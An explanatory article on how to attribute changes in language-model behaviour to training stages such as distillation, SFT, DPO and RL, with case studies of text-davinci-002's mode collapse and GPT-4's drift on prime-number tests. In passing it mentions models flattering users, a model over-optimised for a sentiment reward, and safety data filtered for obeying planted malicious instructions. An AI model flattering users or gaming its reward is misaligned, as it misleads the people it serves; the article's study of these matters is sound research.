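# Finding which part of training changed a model's behaviour: alignment training, distillation and other causes

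## Training stages, distillation, and what it means for a stage to cause a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. Each stage has its own data and objective, and starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Large developers release a new version every few months. A generation is a version considered as the successor to an earlier one from the same developer.

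Successive generations of a model differ in behaviour as well as skill. A new model may flatter its users less than the old one did, refuse more requests, or overuse a particular word. People then attribute the change to part of the training, saying for example that reinforcement learning made the model cautious, or that it picked up the word from the model that wrote its training data. These causal claims compare the released model with the one the developer would have had without that part of training. In most cases nobody has trained that other model, so testing the claim requires defining it precisely and then either training it or finding a reasonable substitute.

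### From pretraining to serving

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. Midtraining continues this training on a much smaller set of documents, which the developer picks to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics. The result is the base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

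Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own complete responses, called rollouts, and training makes those that earned a high reward more probable. The reward may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs.

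After training, two more choices shape what users see. The developer writes a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, and decides how to run the model, often with weights rounded to save memory and fixed settings for how randomly it picks tokens.

Real pipelines follow this outline loosely. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best documented, with the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) released for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained it on 100 billion and then trained it on another 50 billion so that it could handle long documents. They trained the version that reasons before answering further, using about 2.3 million SFT examples, a pool of 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 RL prompts. The stages overlap,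 however. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare for the later stages, so an Olmo 3 without SFT would still have been trained on many instructions with suitable replies.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different order. The largest Qwen3 models went through SFT on long chains of reasoning, then RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, then a second round of SFT that taught them to answer either with or without reasoning, and finally RL on more than twenty kinds of task. Six smaller models skipped all four stages and learned from the large ones instead, which took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B therefore share a name and generation but have different training histories, so a difference in their behaviour may have nothing to do with size.

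The third example is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run on consumer hardware. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used a much larger model of its own, Muse Spark, to help train it from pretraining onwards. The training included every form of distillation now in common use: Muse Spark's probabilities guided nearly all of the pretraining, its rollouts were used as SFT data, and it scored Muse Glimmer's own rollouts in a stage between SFT and RL.

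### Three ways to distil

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

The richest signal comes from matching probabilities. At each position in a text the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training shrinks the gap between the teacher's distribution p_T and the student's distribution p_S. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

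KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The student learns from this which token the teacher ranks first and also which alternatives came close. Abtahizadeh and colleagues stored only the 256 highest-scoring tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 202,048, and trained on the divergence for the first 95% of pretraining. For the last 5% they switched to ordinary prediction of the real text, to correct the bias that comes from discarding the rest of the list.

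Imitating responses is simpler. The teacher writes answers, and the student undergoes SFT on them as if a person had written them. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be another company's model. For Olmo 3, a Qwen model called QwQ-32B wrote much of the mathematics and code, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the answers to chat and safety prompts.

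Imitation has a known weakness. During training the student continues the teacher's sentences, whereas in use it continues its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation removes the mismatch: the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores it token by token. The GLM-5 team, in *GLM-5* (2026), scores each token by

log [ π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) ],

with π standing for the probability that each model gives the token in that context. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the score is about −1.10 and the token becomes less likely. The team puts this score into its RL formula at the place where the reward normally enters. Mechanically, then, the stage is reinforcement learning with a teacher in place of a reward.

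### Alignment training and distillation overlap

The same training example can be both alignment training and distillation. Alignment training is any training meant to shape a model's conduct and values rather than its skills, while "distillation" refers to where the training signal comes from. People often ask which of the two made a model behave as it does, but that question wrongly assumes they are mutually exclusive.

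In two stages of Olmo 3's training, alignment training was also distillation. The SFT data for the 7B model included about 90,000 safety prompts with responses written by DeepSeek R1. Training on R1's refusals is alignment training because of its purpose, and it is also distillation because another model wrote them. The preference data included about 12,000 further safety prompts. For every prompt in that set, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses. The pairing assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so this preference training also pulls Olmo 3 towards Qwen3 32B. The RL stage is a borderline case, in which Qwen3 32B also graded open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. A grade is neither an output to copy nor a probability to match, but it still trains Olmo 3 towards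 the kinds of responses that Qwen3 32B rates highly.

The overlap goes further in Muse Glimmer. To teach it discretion with private information, the Meta team gave Muse Spark a detailed system prompt about what to share with whom, collected the resulting conversations, and deleted the system prompt from them before training. Muse Glimmer thus learned to do by default what Muse Spark did under instruction, a technique known as prompt distillation. For safety, the team had Muse Spark generate conversations under a written constitution and discarded those in which it obeyed a planted malicious instruction, or refused or failed to finish a legitimate task. RL afterwards penalised oversharing and rewarded proper handling of attacks. Muse Glimmer's discretion can be credited to "distillation" or to "privacy training", but both terms refer to the same conversations.

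Two narrower questions can replace the muddled one. The first is whether the behaviour would change if another teacher answered the same safety prompts, which tests the effect of the data's source. The second is whether it would change if the developer removed the safety prompts and kept everything else the teacher wrote, which tests the effect of the data's purpose. Both questions can be answered, and their answers can differ.

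A stage's label also doesn't determine the direction of its effect. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of Olmo 3 7B that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Continuing SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, but using the same kind of responses as the preferred half of DPO pairs raised it to 72.9. They conjecture that the model had already learned from better answers than these, so imitating them made it worse, while it could still learn from the contrast with a much worse answer. A stage's purpose doesn't reliably predict its effects either. When the team ran the RL stage of the 32B model for longer, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, a far larger change than the move from SFT to DPO had produced. The RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat. None of these categories is safety, though the chat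 prompts may well include some risky requests.

### The stage effect

A precise claim needs a definition of what the stage contributed. Let Y be some measure of behaviour, for instance the percentage of prompts on which a model flatters the user. Write Y(1) for its value when the stage took place and Y(0) for its value when the stage did not. The stage effect is

Y(1) − Y(0).

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the potential-outcomes framework, a standard way of describing cause and effect in statistics. Y(0) is the outcome for a model that skips the updates of one stage and carries out all the others. For any finished model, only one of the two values, Y(0) or Y(1), can be observed, and the other is counterfactual. A doctor has the same difficulty with a patient who either took the drug or did not, but a developer can train the model again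 without the stage.

One obstacle to doing so is the amount of compute required. Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage took about 47 of those days, and SFT, DPO and RL together took nine. A developer can realistically rerun the last nine days without DPO, but rerunning the first 47 to test how one source of documents affected the model's behaviour is much less practical. Controlled evidence is therefore most plentiful for late stages and small models, regardless of which stages cause the behaviours.

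In this definition, "all the others as before" could mean that the other stages keep the same recipe or the same data. These can differ because a later stage's data can depend on the model it starts from. Before RL on the 7B model, Ettinger and colleagues had the starting checkpoint attempt each problem eight times and dropped the problems that it solved more than 62.5% of the time. If the preceding stage is left out, the same recipe selects different problems. The dependence is even more direct during RL itself, since the model trains on rollouts that it has just generated. An experimenter has to decide whether to hold the recipe or the data fixed, and should tell the reader which.

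### Four experiments that answer different questions

The simplest test is to leave the stage out and run all the later stages. This directly estimates the stage's effect on the final model, including how later stages amplify or undo it.

Comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after a stage takes less compute than retraining without that stage. For the last stage, the two methods are equivalent. For any earlier stage, the comparison measures the immediate effect, which may not survive later training. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, Olmo 3 32B scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, a gain of 9.5 points. The score then fell to 74.2 after RL, and to 69.1 after the longer RL run. The released model shows no net gain over its SFT checkpoint, but we can't tell from these scores whether DPO still contributes anything to it. Without DPO, the same long RL run might have ended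 well below 69.1, or at the same score.

An experimenter can also keep the stage and replace its data, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of more training. While choosing the SFT data for Olmo 3, the team exchanged the coding examples in a small trial mix for others, and the average score over nine benchmarks fell from 39.2 to as low as 34.5. They also tried adding sets of up to 100,000 examples to a base mix of 100,000. Adding examples of precise instruction-following raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4, and adding safety examples raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 19.0 to 33.0. These additions are harder to interpret than the exchanges because they also increase the amount of training. The 35-point gain in instruction-following is surely due to the content of the added examples, but much of the chat gain from safety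 examples could come from extra practice in writing answers of any kind.

When experimenters change an early stage, they have to rerun the later stages on both the changed and unchanged versions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) does this with OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. It starts with a treated midtraining run and a control, then applies SFT, DPO and two rounds of RL to both with identical settings.

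Finally, one can add a stage to a pipeline that lacked it. Abtahizadeh and colleagues report that adding on-policy distillation between SFT and RL consistently gave better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL. This kind of experiment shows what a stage can do, but not that the stage caused a trait in a released model, which may have acquired it by another route. It also needs a control with an equal amount of neutral training, because any further training shifts a model somewhat. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for such placebo controls whenever someone explains a change between two versions of a model. They also ask researchers to test both versions under matched conditions and to distinguish correlations from evidence from interventions.

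### What else changes between generations

Developers change many things at once between released generations of a model, so comparing two generations is not the same as running any of these four experiments. A confound is anything that changed along with the suspected cause and could explain the result instead. Seven kinds of confound come up repeatedly.

| What may differ | A documented case |
|---|---|
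| Base model | Midtraining alone raised Olmo 3 7B's average in mathematics from 23.5 to 59.8, before any assistant training |
| Data | One exchange of coding examples cost a trial version of Olmo 4.7 points on average |
| Teacher | The large Qwen3 models taught the small ones; Olmo 3 learned from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B |
| Objective | Similar Qwen3 32B responses lowered Olmo 3's average under SFT and raised it under DPO |
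| Amount of training | Going from 750 to 2,300 RL steps raised Olmo 3 32B from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions |
| System prompt | A single line sets Muse Glimmer to one of four strengths of reasoning |
| Serving | Rounding Muse Glimmer's weights to fit a 24 GB machine lowered its average over 15 benchmarks from 75.7 to 74.8 |

In the last two rows, the weights stay the same or nearly so, and anyone who has them can test these explanations in an afternoon by changing the prompt or loading the full-precision version. Testing the other five explanations requires training.

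### A worked example

Suppose a developer's new model flatters users on 12% of test prompts, and the old one did so on 20%. The two changes were a newer teacher and an added RL stage. The developer also trains the two missing combinations, which are the newer teacher without the RL stage and the older teacher with it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Flattery rate | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
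| Old teacher | 20% | 14% |
| New teacher | 13% | 12% |

RL removed 6 points with the old teacher but only 1 with the new one. Both figures are correct stage effects, each for its own pipeline. The difference between them, 6 − 1 = 5 points, is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one stage depends on whether the other took place. Calculating it from the teacher's side gives the same result, since switching to the new teacher removes 7 points without RL and 2 points with it.

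The total fall is 8 points, and how it divides between RL and the new teacher depends on which is added first. If RL is added first, it accounts for 6 points and the teacher for 2. If the teacher is added first, it accounts for 7 points and RL for 1. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages over both orders and gives RL 3.5 points and the teacher 4.5. These shares add up to 8, but they are a convention for dividing credit, and RL doesn't remove 3.5 points in any row of the table. A developer deciding whether to keep the RL stage alongside the new teacher needs the effect of RL when that teacher is already in place, which is 1 point.

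Then there is noise. Suppose each of the four rates comes from 500 prompts. A rate p from n independent prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n, and when one rate is subtracted from another the variances add. For the effect of RL with the new teacher the standard error is

√(0.13 × 0.87/500 + 0.12 × 0.88/500) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. An observed reduction of 1 point is thus compatible with RL having reduced flattery by 5 points, and also with its having increased it by 3. The 6-point effect with the old teacher has a standard error of 2.4 and stands out clearly. The interaction combines all four rates, so its standard error is larger, about 3.2 points, and 5 points lies only 1.6 standard errors from zero. With these data the developer could fairly claim that RL reduced flattery under the old teacher. It could not fairly claim that RL did less under the new one, however obvious that looks in the table.

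Reducing the standard error of the 1-point difference to half a point would take nearly 9,000 prompts in each cell. Using the same prompts in all four cells also reduces the error, because some prompts elicit flattery from any model and a matched comparison cancels that out.

Using more prompts does not reduce seed variation, which is the difference between training runs that are identical except for random choices such as the order of the data. If repeating a run typically moved the flattery rate by 1 point (again an invented figure), the standard error of the 1-point difference would grow from 2.1 to about 2.5, and that of the interaction from 3.2 to about 3.7. Only more training runs can reduce this part of the error, and they cost more than extra prompts.

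### Two real tables of the same form

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with and without DPO and RL, in all four combinations. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the model scored 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with RL and 74.1 with both. The team writes that RL "yields greater improvements" after DPO than directly after SFT, but in these averages RL added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8 points). The model with DPO finished higher because it started higher, so its final score doesn't show that RL had a larger effect.

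The interaction of 0.4 points in the average is about the same size as its standard error from testing noise alone, which is also roughly 0.4, so the average is consistent with the effects of the two stages simply adding together. The estimate of that standard error comes from the team's own measurements of noise. They ran every benchmark three times on each of 14 models and found standard deviations from about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, down to 0.16 on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

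On individual benchmarks, the effect of RL differed more with and without DPO than it did on average. On BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning tasks, RL lowered the score by 0.9 points without DPO and raised it by 3.1 with DPO. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it raised the score by 2.9 points without DPO and lowered it by 1.7 with DPO. These interactions, of 4.0 and 4.6 points, are several times the testing noise, but they run in opposite directions and so largely cancel in the average. The team trained each combination only once, so it is unknown whether the interactions would reappear in a second set of runs. The difficulty filter also selected different RL problems for the two starting points, though the team found that the SFT model did about as well with either selection.

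*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger interaction. The experiment added a stage of on-policy distillation, with the model as its own teacher, to the base version of Qwen3 1.7B with and without SFT. Without SFT, the added stage reduced the share of correct attempts on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 3.8% to 2.9%, a drop of 0.9 points. With SFT, the share fell from 12.9% to 2.5%, a drop of 10.4 points.

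That contrast is partly arithmetic, because a model that scores 3.8% cannot lose 10 points. The added stage removed about a quarter of the correct answers without SFT and four fifths with it, so the interaction is smaller in proportional terms but still present. The loss without SFT is also tiny in absolute terms, from nine correct answers to seven with eight attempts at each problem, so testing the stage only on the base model would have made it look nearly harmless. The loss with SFT is unmistakable, and the other measurements suggest a reason. After SFT and self-distillation together, the average response grew from about 22,000 tokens to 36,000 and the share in the proper format fell from 61% to 6%, as one would expect if most responses ran on without reaching an answer.

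### Immediate and original cause

In the invented example, the new teacher accounted for most of the fall in flattery. The teacher's developer may have trained it with RL against flattery, and the student then learned from the resulting responses. If so, SFT on those responses is the immediate cause, the stage that put the trait into the student. The original cause is the training that first produced the trait, which in this case would be the teacher's RL.

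Current pipelines produce this situation by design. For Muse Glimmer, Abtahizadeh and colleagues collected Muse Spark's rollouts from several of its RL runs, including runs with human feedback. They kept rollouts whose reward exceeded a threshold and gave priority to those from later checkpoints, which had undergone the most RL. SFT then trained Muse Glimmer to imitate behaviour that RL had selected in Muse Spark. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models for areas such as coding and office work, each with its own SFT and RL, and then combining them into the released model by on-policy distillation. Distillation was the last stage, but RL produced much of what it transferred.

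The GLM-5 team found that successive rounds of RL eroded skills from earlier rounds, so it added a final distillation stage that restores them, with earlier checkpoints of GLM-5 as the teachers. Removing this stage would presumably weaken some of them. A researcher who tried this could correctly conclude that distillation was the immediate cause of the final model having them, even though SFT and earlier RL first taught those skills.

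Researchers can look for the immediate cause by varying the student's training while keeping the teacher fixed. To find the original cause, they have to vary the teacher. They can train one student on responses from the teacher's checkpoint before RL and another on responses from its checkpoint after RL, using the same prompts and amount of training for both. Outsiders can rarely do this because developers seldom release a teacher's intermediate checkpoints.

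Which cause matters depends on what the developer is trying to decide. To remove a trait from the current model, it can filter the teacher's responses, as the Meta team did when it excluded rollouts that revealed the teacher's identity. If it also wants to know whether the trait will return in the next generation, it has to find out how the next teacher was trained.

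## text-davinci-002: repetitive output blamed on the wrong training method

In 2022 OpenAI offered outside developers several language models, including davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which it had trained to follow instructions. In November a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a forum post about how little text-davinci-002's answers varied. The post is now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, but its original title was *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*.

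Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning (RL) in which the reward comes from people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, then trained a reward model to predict which of several outputs people would prefer, and finally used the RL algorithm PPO to make high-reward outputs more probable. OpenAI offered text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model, so Janus and many others assumed it had gone through all three steps.

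### What Janus observed

"Mode collapse" here means a drastic bias towards particular completions. Janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, which samples tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. It replied each time, in nearly identical words, that the question has no one answer. The model often gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. The replies from davinci varied far more.

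Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each number a probability of just under 1%. Davinci's distribution was fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across several wordings of the request, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

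Janus tested the simplest explanation, that training had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon became nonsense without first becoming more varied. Editing a reply partway through didn't help much either. The model continued from the change and then returned to its template, sometimes ending with the same sentence word for word.

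A prompt for a story in the style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired by an AI system, also kept producing one outcome, in which the narrator walks out. This suggests that the model had not simply memorised a cautious answer to controversial questions. Some prompts restored variety. For example, when the request for a number imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave a more even spread than davinci.

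These were demonstrations on chosen prompts, with no estimate of how often collapse occurred in ordinary use. Davinci was also probably the wrong baseline. Janus suspected that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which had more pretraining. This matters little for the random-number test, because code-davinci-002's answers were typically close to davinci's.

### The correction

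On 19 November Janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that several credible sources said OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the assumption that it was trained that way. The assumption had also seemed plausible because pretraining rewards a model for probabilities that match the uncertainty in the text, whereas RL rewards it for concentrating on whatever scores best.

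OpenAI first described the method publicly in a side note, as "similar but slightly different" from the one in the paper. Its later index of models for researchers was more specific. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model. Whether OpenAI misled people is still disputed. In a 2025 forum thread, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one participant accused the company of lying, and another replied that its documentation was easy to misread but contained no explicit lie.

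The observations still stood after the correction, but they were no longer evidence that RLHF was the cause. RLHF can still cause repetitive output. Janus retold an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard to maximise a reward for positive sentiment. The model's stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

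### A comparison with text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 made a more direct comparison possible. In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by the entropy of their random numbers,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each number. An even spread over 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number takes 70% and the rest share the remainder equally, the entropy falls to 2.9 bits. If the favourite takes only 10%, the entropy is still 6.4 bits, so this measure registers strong collapse well and mild collapse poorly.

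The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, including two that imitated a computer terminal, no model consistently had the highest entropy. The post also reports ten completions by davinci of the story about the lawyer. Someone left in six of them, and three others became repetitive. Those samples used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, but they show that the ending was not unique to text-davinci-002.

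The author suggested that RLHF might preserve variety better than SFT because it usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, which limits how far the probabilities can move. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. However, the reference is normally the model RL starts from. In OpenAI's published recipe that is the fine-tuned model, so the penalty would not restore any variety that SFT had removed. The author also conceded that the mathematical limit on the change in entropy might be too loose to matter.

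One commenter who had written poetry with the models disagreed, having found davinci the most varied, text-davinci-002 less so, and text-davinci-003 the least. The commenter suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, since a model can have many ways to word each sentence and still lead every story to a wedding.

Later measurements support that suspicion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories from the base and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B. The reasoning version's wording was more varied, with an index of distinct word sequences of 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base version, but its stories were more alike in content, as the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

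Even with a better measure, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would not isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned that its models might have been trained on different data even when they used the same method. It also didn't disclose whether text-davinci-003 had gone through FeedME before PPO.

### Could fine-tuning have copied the effects of RLHF?

FeedME trains a model on other models' outputs, so the narrowness might have come from an earlier model. A commenter on Janus's correction had asked Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, which models produced the top-rated samples. He answered, "A mix of previously trained models", and said very few, if any, of the samples came from base models. The commenter argued that if an RLHF-trained model that behaved the same way had produced them, RLHF had shaped the behaviour and fine-tuning had only "cloned" it.

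FeedME could also have narrowed the answers without any help from RLHF. Let q(y) be the probability that the source model writes answer y to some prompt, and s(y) the probability that raters give that answer full marks. The answers that survive selection have the distribution

p(y) ∝ q(y) · s(y),

and SFT trains the new model towards p. Suppose the source uses a stock answer 20% of the time, and raters give full marks to 40% of the stock answers but only 10% of the others. The stock answer then makes up 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08), or 50%, of the training samples. Now suppose instead that an RLHF-trained source already uses the stock answer half the time and the raters have no preference. The result is again 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why text-davinci-002's output can't reveal which process produced it.

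The March 2023 post objected that text-davinci-003 did not collapse in the same way, which suggested that samples from RLHF models were not to blame. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have supplied text-davinci-002's training data. Better evidence comes from the earlier paper, where most of the outputs that raters compared for InstructGPT came from supervised models and only some from PPO models. OpenAI said in a side note that the deployed models used the same human feedback data. If FeedME drew its samples from that pool, RLHF-trained models probably wrote only a minority of them.

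Settling the question would require knowing how OpenAI had trained each source model, what share of the samples each one supplied, and how varied its answers were before the raters selected among them. OpenAI published none of this information. It could also have tested the effect of the source by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 twice, once on top-rated answers from an RLHF-trained model and once on answers to the same prompts from a model without RLHF. Google researchers later ran a similar comparison by changing the teacher of a Gemini model.

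### Raters' taste for the typical

The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* traced the loss of variety to the people who rate the answers. According to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts them perfectly reproduces the raters' preference.

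Under RLHF the effect compounds. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and r(y) the reward, the ideal result of training is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. Suppose that the reward is the true quality of the answer plus a bonus for typicality, α · log π_ref(y). Between answers of equal quality, the result is then proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is twice β, an answer that began twice as probable as an equally good rival ends up eight times as probable.

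The same taste can affect FeedME training by making s(y) larger for typical answers. So a model could show a symptom people associate with RLHF because it learned from the same kind of human judgement by another method. Nobody has shown how much of text-davinci-002's behaviour this explains. Raising probabilities to a power resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens, and Janus found that turning the temperature back up did not restore variety.

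Changing the prompt may work better. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picking among them at random. Like Janus's Python prompt, this relies on the model still being able to produce the less typical answers.

### Where open models lose variety

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF models built from the same base model. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the comparison showed that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. But comparing SFT with RLHF cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed. To measure that, researchers need the base model and every checkpoint after it, which were available in two studies from 2026.

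Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten responses per prompt from each released stage of OLMo 2 7B. They used a separate base model to measure how surprising one response remained given the other nine, then multiplied this by a measure of coherence so that random text would not score as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the final answers.

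The table shows what percentage of the base model's variety remained after each stage. The two studies measured variety differently, so figures are comparable only within the same study.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, general chat prompts | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B, prompts chosen to test novelty | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 38% | 34% | 38% |
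| Olmo 3 7B, direct-answer version | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RL straight from the base | – | – | 93% |

OLMo 2 had its largest loss at SFT and almost none at RL. Part of the SFT loss may come from formatting, because Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the bare prompt and the later checkpoints a chat template. The small losses at RL are also weak evidence about RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022, because the RL stages of these models relied mainly on automatic checks. The closest counterpart to learning from human preferences in these models' training is DPO.

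The direct-answer version of Olmo 3 started SFT from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. This second round of SFT raised variety by 24 points, to 62%. It seems to have caused a 38% loss only if you compare the result with the base model. The increase agrees with *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, which found that SFT can move variety in either direction, depending on the model and the data.

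Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to their data. The reasoning version's SFT responses came from only two teachers, while the direct-answer version learned from a wider range of sources. They ruled out reasoning before answering as the cause, because making the reasoning models skip that step did not bring the variety back. But the two versions also had different starting points. Fine-tuning the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in the other, would separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

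RL applied directly to the base model may have preserved variety partly because it changed the model so little, so the earlier 93% figure doesn't prove that RL is harmless. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models trained this way solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the full reasoning version.

Some of the lost variety had also consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, but 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

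The uncertainty about FeedME's samples also applies to Olmo 3. Its reasoning version lost most of its variety during SFT, but DeepSeek had used RL to train R1, one of the two teachers. An undated essay, *Generative AI mode collapse*, claims that models without RLHF become narrow by training on ChatGPT's outputs, but it doesn't include a controlled test. Measuring how varied the two teachers' answers are on the same prompts would show whether they could have passed the narrowness on to Olmo 3.

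## Changes caused by serving, prompts or the test itself

The dispute over text-davinci-002 was about which kind of training had changed the model. But a model's answers can also get worse without any change to its weights, because the developer changed its system prompt or the software that runs it. A test can also exaggerate a small change, or make one kind of change look like another.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

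By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model on the same prompts. One task was to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

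The first version of the study tested only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can do very well on such a test by always answering "prime", and very badly by always answering "composite". They tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes no smaller than 30. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, while the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's default guess had flipped and that neither snapshot had really been checking whether the numbers were prime.

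A test with both kinds of number can separate a lost ability from a changed default. Let h be the share of primes that the model calls prime, and f the share of composites that it calls prime. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

½ + (h − f)/2.

A model that ignores the number has h = f and scores 50%, whichever answer it favours. If only its favourite answer changes, h and f change by the same amount and accuracy stays at 50%. On primes alone, accuracy is h, which changes in both cases.

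Chen and colleagues revised the study and added 500 composites. The middle row of this table follows from the other two by arithmetic.

| GPT-4, answers correct | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June snapshot was guessing "composite" nearly every time. But the March snapshot scored well above 50%, so it could tell some composites from primes, probably the easy ones. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called only such numbers composite would get about 67% of the composites right, close to the 70.4% in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded these numbers, so the March snapshot looked no better than the June one in their test.

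Most of the remaining difference came from written reasoning. The June snapshot did not reason step by step when asked, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June one 51.0%, so the gap narrowed from 33 points to 9. A second arithmetic task followed the same pattern, with the March snapshot far ahead (83.6% to 35.2%) when the prompt asked for reasoning and slightly behind (27.0% to 32.0%) when it did not. The June snapshot may well have kept the ability and stopped using it. Scoring it again with a prompt that does make it write out its steps would test this.

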